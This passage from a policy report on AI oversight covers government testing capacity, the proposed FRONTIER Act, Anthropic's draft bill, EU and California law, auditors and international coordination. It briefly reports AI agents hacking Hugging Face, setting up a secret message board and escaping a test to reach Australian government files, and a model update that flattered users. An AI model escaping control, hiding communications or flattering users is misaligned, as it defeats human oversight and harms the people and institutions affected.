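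The movement of staff between AI companies and government brings expertise to oversight bodies but threatens their independence. Several of UK AISI's leaders previously led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they know how frontier companies work and where a test might miss something. But an official who hopes to return to one of those companies may hesitate to offend it. A long ban on returning would reduce that risk but also discourage people from joining government. Shorter bans, requirements to sell shares and a rule against evaluating a recent employer are more practical, although the field has so few companies that even the rule on recent employers could exclude an expert from much of the work.

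Secondments bring people in faster because the recruits keep their old jobs. UK AISI has drawn staff from intelligence agencies and universities, and its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. US law lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies for up to four years. Fellowships such as Moran's can bring a specialist into an office that has never had one. Both are good ways to start, but borrowed experts eventually leave and take their experience with them. Outside organisations that pay their salaries may also gain influence.

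Fees on industry can provide steadier money than yearly budget negotiations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992 and used the money to hire more reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Critics worry that the agency has come to treat companies as customers paying for speed. A legislature can limit this risk by fixing the fee in law, collecting it whatever the agency decides, and giving the companies no say in who is hired.

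### How many testers would a government need?

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose eight developers each make six major releases a year, and each release takes 40 person-weeks to test. A full-time tester works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training. The number needed is

developers × releases per year × person-weeks per test ÷ 44

or 8 × 6 × 40 ÷ 44. The total workload is 1,920 person-weeks, which requires about 44 testers. At $400,000 each for salary, benefits and ordinary office costs, they would cost $17.6 million a year.

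CAISSI's entire $10 million would pay for 25 such testers, who could examine about 27 of the 48 releases. That would leave no money for computing, managers or research. UK AISI could pay for all 44 testers needed with a fifth of its budget, but it would then have fewer people for its other work.

The next table changes the assumptions, rounding up to whole people.

| Assumption changed | Testers | Yearly cost |
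|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | $17.6 million |
| 6 person-weeks per test | 7 | $2.8 million |
| 3 major releases per developer | 22 | $8.8 million |
| 80 person-weeks per test | 88 | $35.2 million |
| 4 extra tests a year of each developer's internal models | 73 | $29.2 million |
| Testers stay 2 years and need 6 months to learn the job | 59 | $23.6 million |
| 12 developers, 12 releases each and 80 person-weeks per test | 262 | $104.8 million |

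Doubling the number of developers, releases or weeks per test has the same effect, so the least certain assumptions matter most. Leading developers are fairly easy to count, but it is hard to say how long an adequate test takes. The two outsiders who found gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring needed three weeks, or six person-weeks if they worked full time. A full examination of a model's abilities, safeguards and training could take many times as long.

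The definition of a "major release" is almost as important. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably not have counted as one, yet it changed how the model treated millions of people. Testing only new models would miss some dangerous changes, but testing every update would require a huge staff. A sensible compromise might be a short automated check for ordinary updates and a full test when a model's training, tools or safeguards change substantially.

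Pay affects the agency's ability to hire more than it affects the total cost. Paying 44 testers $200,000 each would cost only $8.8 million, but that saving is worthless if half the posts stay empty. Turnover also reduces the value of the money spent. If 59 testers stay two years each, the agency has to replace about 30 every year.

The calculation leaves out inspectors, lawyers, incident response and computing. Officials could plausibly face 20,000 incident reports, given the tens of thousands under investigation in September 2026. Spending one hour on each, to read it and ask a few questions, would take about 12 full-time employees. A serious break-in could occupy a whole team for weeks.

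Based on its accounts, UK AISI's budget is as much as $880,000 for each technical employee, which includes other staff and costs. At that rate, an agency with 44 testers would need about $39 million a year, almost four times CAISSI's budget. If eight developers covered this equally through a fee, each would pay less than $5 million a year.

Yearly averages also hide busy periods. An agency would need 40 people to finish a 40-person-week test within a week, as quickly as the joint team reported on Kimi K3. If two developers released models in the same week, it would need 80. With four weeks of access before each release, 20 people could do both tests.

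## Legal powers, and who should do the evaluating

An agency with 44 good testers could discover that a model was dangerous and still be unable to stop its release without a law granting that power. The most developed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest developers to hire private evaluators and allow the Commerce Department to suspend a model.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

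Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees the same day, and the bill's record showed no further step by 9 September. In August, Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and, after the Hugging Face incident, for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress does not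 pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Duties increase with a company's size over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained such a model or begun to | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
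| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A company that spent billions trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would therefore have only the lightest duties, however dangerous its models were.

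The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon beyond what is publicly available, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

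A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover many small harms that add up to a large one. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold.

The attack on Hugging Face did far too little damage to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI would probably still have had to report it, because the bill lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that companies must disclose. The bill does not define loss of control, so companies and officials could disagree about whether an agent's misbehaviour qualifies.

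The bill's safety standard is looser than it first appears, because a company meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the ordinary cost-benefit test that Arrow and Fisher considered incomplete. The model in the earlier worked example would pass it, even though waiting to learn whether the model was dangerous was worth almost twice as much as releasing it at once. The bill also does not explain how to weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of mass death, so evaluators would have to decide that for themselves.

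### Reports and licensed evaluators

A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its models' weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Each company would choose its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework.

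Companies would also send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries would cover systems like the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 72 hours would start only when the company had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its models had set up a secret message board, and this deadline would not have made it check sooner.

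The very largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Developers would have to give their IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

The evaluator would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the government at the same time so that the company could not press for changes before officials saw the findings. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the evaluator would have seven days to report that. This is a good answer to Brundage and colleagues' warning that audits quickly go out of date. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, which would make it harder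 for a Commerce Secretary to hide an embarrassing report.

The bill is weaker on what happens after a critical report. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate, but the bill does not directly oblige the company to make the recommended changes. The department might be able to require them through its own rules, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill requiring them.

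The developer would also choose its evaluator and presumably pay it. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing the licence would therefore have to be the main incentive for evaluators to be careful.

### Stopping a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would take effect when the company received it. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close.

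A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the suspension lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

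Courts could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order, but only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The government could therefore stop a model first and argue about it later, which is the right sequence if the feared harm is permanent and a suspension lasts only weeks.

The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the deadlines. The bill defines it as "present or impending". A model that can help someone make a biological weapon, but that nobody has yet misused, might not meet that definition. If officials had to wait for evidence of a plot, they would often act too late.

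An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, so distillation would be a less useful way around the order. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly act with them, not strangers who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

The US government has already stopped a hosted model without such a law. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because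 of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would lose some freedom to improvise, but companies and the public would get written reasons, time limits and court review.

### What changed between June and July

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that its sponsors released in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows how much they changed the text in a month.

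| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CAISI, with a permanent basis in law | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from evaluators and large developers | No budget; fees cover only the register of developers |
| Hiring | Pay above the normal federal scale for technical experts | No special provision |
| Power to stop a model | Not in the summary | Emergency orders |
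| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with double back pay | No protection |
| Limits on state laws | All laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date |

The sponsors added the power to stop a model and removed the money and staff that officials would need to judge when to use it. The bill defines the new under secretary only as a person appointed by the Commerce Secretary. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules for company frameworks and for licensing evaluators, define which changes to a model require a new report, and open confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks. The Secretary would have to consult this official before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

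The June draft's $100 million would have been ten times CAISI's present budget. At UK AISI's rate of spending, it would have supported about 110 technical staff. But the draft only authorised the money, and Congress would still have had to provide it in a separate spending law.

Some of the missing support could come from another bill. In June the House Science Committee advanced a proposal by Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so Congress would have to connect the two.

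The bill also mishandles technical progress. In their regular reviews of the computing and spending thresholds, officials would consider more efficient training methods but could only raise the thresholds, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, one ninth of the threshold, and a new developer could reach it without having any duties under the bill. The one-way rule reassures small companies that officials will not gradually extend the law to them. Congress could let officials move the computing threshold in either direction and still give small companies that reassurance by keeping the revenue test.

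Under the bill, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, apply general consumer law and regulate how people use AI. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) expects the bill to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill does not delay the limits on states but gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so for part of that year a company might have no state or federal duty to publish one.

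### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 casualties and $1 billion, but would require Commerce to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

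Hashim objects that these evaluators would certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model, and state laws would be blocked, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than under existing law.

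Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates its own development.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that a court can act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent workplace dangers. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said Anthropic took the casualty and damage thresholds from California law and was willing to reconsider them. He also promised to rewrite the limits on state laws to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

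Mowshowitz replies that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas some AI mistakes would be permanent, so officials need to be able to take a model down before the case is argued. He is right that the power to act should come first, but Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable too, since the government had forced the company to suspend its models only four months earlier. The FRONTIER Act addresses that fear with time limits and later court review, while still letting the government act without first winning a case.

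Involving a court is less of a problem than barring it from deferring to the government's experts, since a judge can issue an emergency order within hours. Without that deference, a judge who has no experts of their own must settle a technical dispute in which the developer will know more about its model than anyone else in the courtroom.

Cimino also explained that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for the draft. The legislation Amodei outlined in November, with its embedded evaluators and speed limits, is stricter than the text the company had given to Congress.

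### What Europe and California can already do

The EU AI Act gives a public body more direct power than either US proposal. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission, through the EU AI Office, has been able to demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also ask for technical access, including to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, even one that is not imminent, it can make the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

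California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not, but it gives the state no power to stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
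|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Licensed evaluators see records, staff and systems; officials can request their evidence | Officials can demand documents and technical access to the model | Officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce, for 45 days and then 90 days at a time, if the risk is imminent | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market | None |
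| Who evaluates | The developer and a private evaluator | The developer; the AI Office can also test | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer pays for evaluation; the government office has no budget | The developer pays for its own tests and the EU for official ones | The developer |
| Deadlines | Incidents within 72 hours; evaluators report at least every six months | Serious incidents without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
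| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer with €50 billion in yearly turnover would face a maximum EU fine of €1.5 billion. A single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would cost at most $365 million a year. Neither sum would matter much to a company that thought it was about to build the most valuable technology in history, so the power to stop a model is more important than the size of the fine.

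A weakness of the EU's law is that its duties generally apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that only its developer uses. The FRONTIER Act is much more explicit about internal use.

Some American states are already moving beyond disclosure requirements. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would probably end these experiments before anyone learned whether they worked.

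### A self-regulator for AI

The FRONTIER Act assigns most of the evaluating to private organisations. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of private evaluator on 14 July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms with funding from those firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

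According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models to the proposed body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

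The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Support from so many of the companies that the body would oversee is a reason to look closely at who would control it, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

Three writers, including former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, consider the FINRA model reasonable in a Council on Foreign Relations article but raise five unresolved questions about it. An evaluator funded by the industry may favour it. FINRA addresses this by giving public members a majority on its board, but they can acquire conflicts of interest too. The body would also discover national security secrets, which FINRA never has, and would become a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not trust an American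 industry body, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. The body would need guaranteed access to models and would have to compete with everyone else for the same few experts. Finally, there is no agreed way to measure the dangers.

To protect the body's independence, they propose that only neutral sources fund the people who write the standards for what counts as "safe". Companies could still fund shared testing tools. This is sensible because a biased standard would affect every later test, while a company gains little by paying for a computer that all evaluators use.

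FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it. AI has no comparable laws or agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. The campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision, and expects an AI self-regulator without such an agency to be weaker still. A self-regulator would therefore add to the work of a government office, because the office would have to supervise it.

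### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 for private auditors under public oversight. They point out that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether an AI company's safety claims are true, although independent auditors routinely check company accounts and the safety of consumer products.

Private auditors could pay market salaries, hire people in weeks, and employ foreign researchers whom a US agency would have to turn away. Public evaluators are not necessarily independent. CAISI stopped publishing its research while the administration was replacing its leaders, and a private auditor with a duty to publish might have been harder to silence.

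The main objection is that auditors may end up serving the companies that hire them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but from the 1970s the agencies charged the firms that issued the securities. A bank selling mortgage securities could then hire whichever agency offered the best rating.

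In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Conflicts of interest were one cause, but the rating agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Regulators had relied on credit ratings to decide how much capital banks needed, but they had little ability to check them. Congress did not give the SEC real authority over the rating agencies until 2006, and it prohibited the SEC from regulating their methods. Anthropic's draft is similar, since the government could not set standards for evaluators. The FRONTIER Act is better because the Commerce Department would have to approve an evaluator's methods before licensing it. But this would help only if officials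 understood the methods well enough to reject a bad one.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would help too. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

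Congress could copy this by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and collect their fees from developers. An AI evaluator's findings would be harder to check than a pollution reading, because two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Assigning evaluators would remove their incentive to please developers, but they could still make honest mistakes.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

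The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated even more than the financial regulators did. It let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this kind of work across the company, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes failed to pass on safety concerns. Boeing was under pressure to finish the aircraft quickly and compete with Airbus.

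An AI evaluator could likewise miss a late change if it tested one version of a model and the company released another. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators continuing access and let Commerce order a new assessment after a substantial modification. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise which modifications mattered, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

Better information would not have been enough on its own. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came in March 2019.

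The FAA could not easily have done all of Boeing's approvals itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The following year, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to review the assumptions behind critical safety features before letting a manufacturer approve them.

A government that delegates AI evaluation would similarly need its own people to approve methods, ask about late changes and repeat some of the tests. If private evaluators did the main tests and the government fully repeated about one in five, it would test ten releases a year. Under the earlier staffing assumptions, that would take nine or ten people instead of 44. Even CAISSI could afford that many. But these staff would have to be as good as the evaluators they were checking, and they would need practice with unreleased models to stay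 that good.

### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to go further and create a new agency for technology. In an article published on 2 December 2026, they say they think the US government has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. They adapt the term from "technical debt", the extra work that builds up when programmers keep patching old code instead of rebuilding it.

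They also argue that nobody can regulate AI well separately from the markets it depends on. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, and people reach those models through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated these older markets. The new agency would therefore enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as on safety testing and transparency, and be ready for whatever technology came next.

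A permanent agency could keep its specialists from one technology to the next, and a wider remit would make it less dependent on a handful of AI companies. But the wider remit would also slow it down, because more industries would lobby against the bill and the agency would have to hire competition lawyers and privacy experts while it was still looking for people to test models. The agency might also neglect catastrophic AI danger, which may produce no complaints for years, in favor of problems that people complain about every day.

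Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrower laws for frontier developers may be necessary now. Congress could therefore combine the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers with the June draft's money and hiring rules, and move the resulting office into a broader agency later.

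## What oversight across borders would require

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend an American company's model, but it could not make Moonshot switch off a server in China. Every country is exposed to models that foreign companies build and fail to control. Governments can reduce some of that exposure by themselves, but for the rest they need other governments to warn them and perhaps to accept inspections.

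### What a government can do alone

Many protections work regardless of what other countries do. A government can make banks and hospitals install security updates quickly, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, and limit what AI agents may do in public offices. It can also test any open-weight model without the developer's help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer's home country can do more, because switching off a hosted model at its source stops it for users everywhere.

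Large markets also have some influence over foreign developers, as the EU does through its AI Act. But a company can respond by withholding its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. That spared Europeans any faults in the models, but it would not have protected them from a hacker using the models elsewhere. A developer could also move its staff and model weights to a country with weaker rules, although it could not move its data centres.

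National rules are least effective against dangers that start abroad. An Australian law on releasing models would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that reached Australian government files, because the agent had escaped from a company test. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

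Governments also fear that restraint will help a rival. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race ahead with AI or hold back, and one of them values the outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

This country should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too, and inspections could give it that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the country would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Inspections alone would then achieve little, and an agreement would also need penalties.

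Nobody knows which case describes the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That sounds more like the second case, although a government in the first case would say much the same if it expected its rival to race.

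### Forums and agreements at the end of 2026

The UN panel has 40 independent experts from all regions. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, released on 1 July 2026, the panel warned, much as Collingridge had, that clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

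The panel can also respond to events. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, as researchers had long feared. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

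The UN's AI panel assesses evidence but cannot compel companies to provide it. Its authority depends on its reputation with scientists and governments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

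The panel's findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 UN member states. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, called for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Dialogue lets countries without AI companies voice their views, but it does not make binding rules. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027, and at METR's rate, the time horizon of AI models will double more than twice between the two meetings.

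National testing institutes have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on automated testing. This technical work is useful, but the network cannot require a developer to provide a model or fix a fault, and China was not a founding member.

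The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and explain how they would respond if their models reached them. The emphasis then moved away from safety. The meetings in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 were called the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. A summit can get heads of government to make promises, but it has no permanent staff to check whether anyone keeps them.

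China has meanwhile promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI development. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The organisation could help its members build expertise, but it might also lead to two groups of countries using different tests.

The most promising recent step is an agreement the United States and China reached during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

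The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese government computers, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message could explain what had happened and help China stop it. But a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on each government learning promptly about incidents inside its own companies, and the United States still relies largely on voluntary disclosure.

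Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The rule is sensible, but neither side can easily check whether the other follows it, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

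### Which countries could pass on a warning

A channel between two governments does not help the other countries that an incident might reach. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, including their ability to share warnings. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The study's contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as academics and safety researchers from several countries.

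The assessment covers six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- risk monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability, including for agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building

Researchers used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether companies must by law report AI incidents. To count, laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions had to date from 2024 or later. Fixed rules then turned the answers into a grade for each of 22 abilities, from S (the highest) to D. Qiao and colleagues treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". They did not combine the grades into an overall score or rank the countries.

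| Ability | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

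Roughly 16 of the 24 governments have stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only about six have them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government could therefore notice a danger and have no routine way to tell anyone else.

The grades may overrate some countries, because a country can get an A for its laws with only a bill before its legislature and an investigation of one AI product. They may also underrate countries that keep their arrangements secret, since a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Intelligence agencies may already exchange warnings that the study could not count, though these would seldom reach countries outside their alliances.

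The average for poorer countries is less reliable because the lower-middle- and low-income group consists only of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. That group's overall level was similar to that of the eight upper-middle-income countries, and both groups were well below the 13 rich countries.

Joint exercises would be a cheap way to improve the weakest results. In April 2026 the World Health Organization simulated a major disease outbreak with several countries to test how they shared information and sent help. Qiao and colleagues suggest that AI officials could learn from such exercises. Governments could hold one without a treaty, and they would soon find out whether their counterparts respond when contacted.

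### How nuclear safeguards work

Some proposals call for inspections as well as warnings, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly using civilian nuclear material to make them.

A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. For any period, inspectors calculate

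material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 505 kg. Five kilograms are missing. That is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, but the loss would still need explaining.

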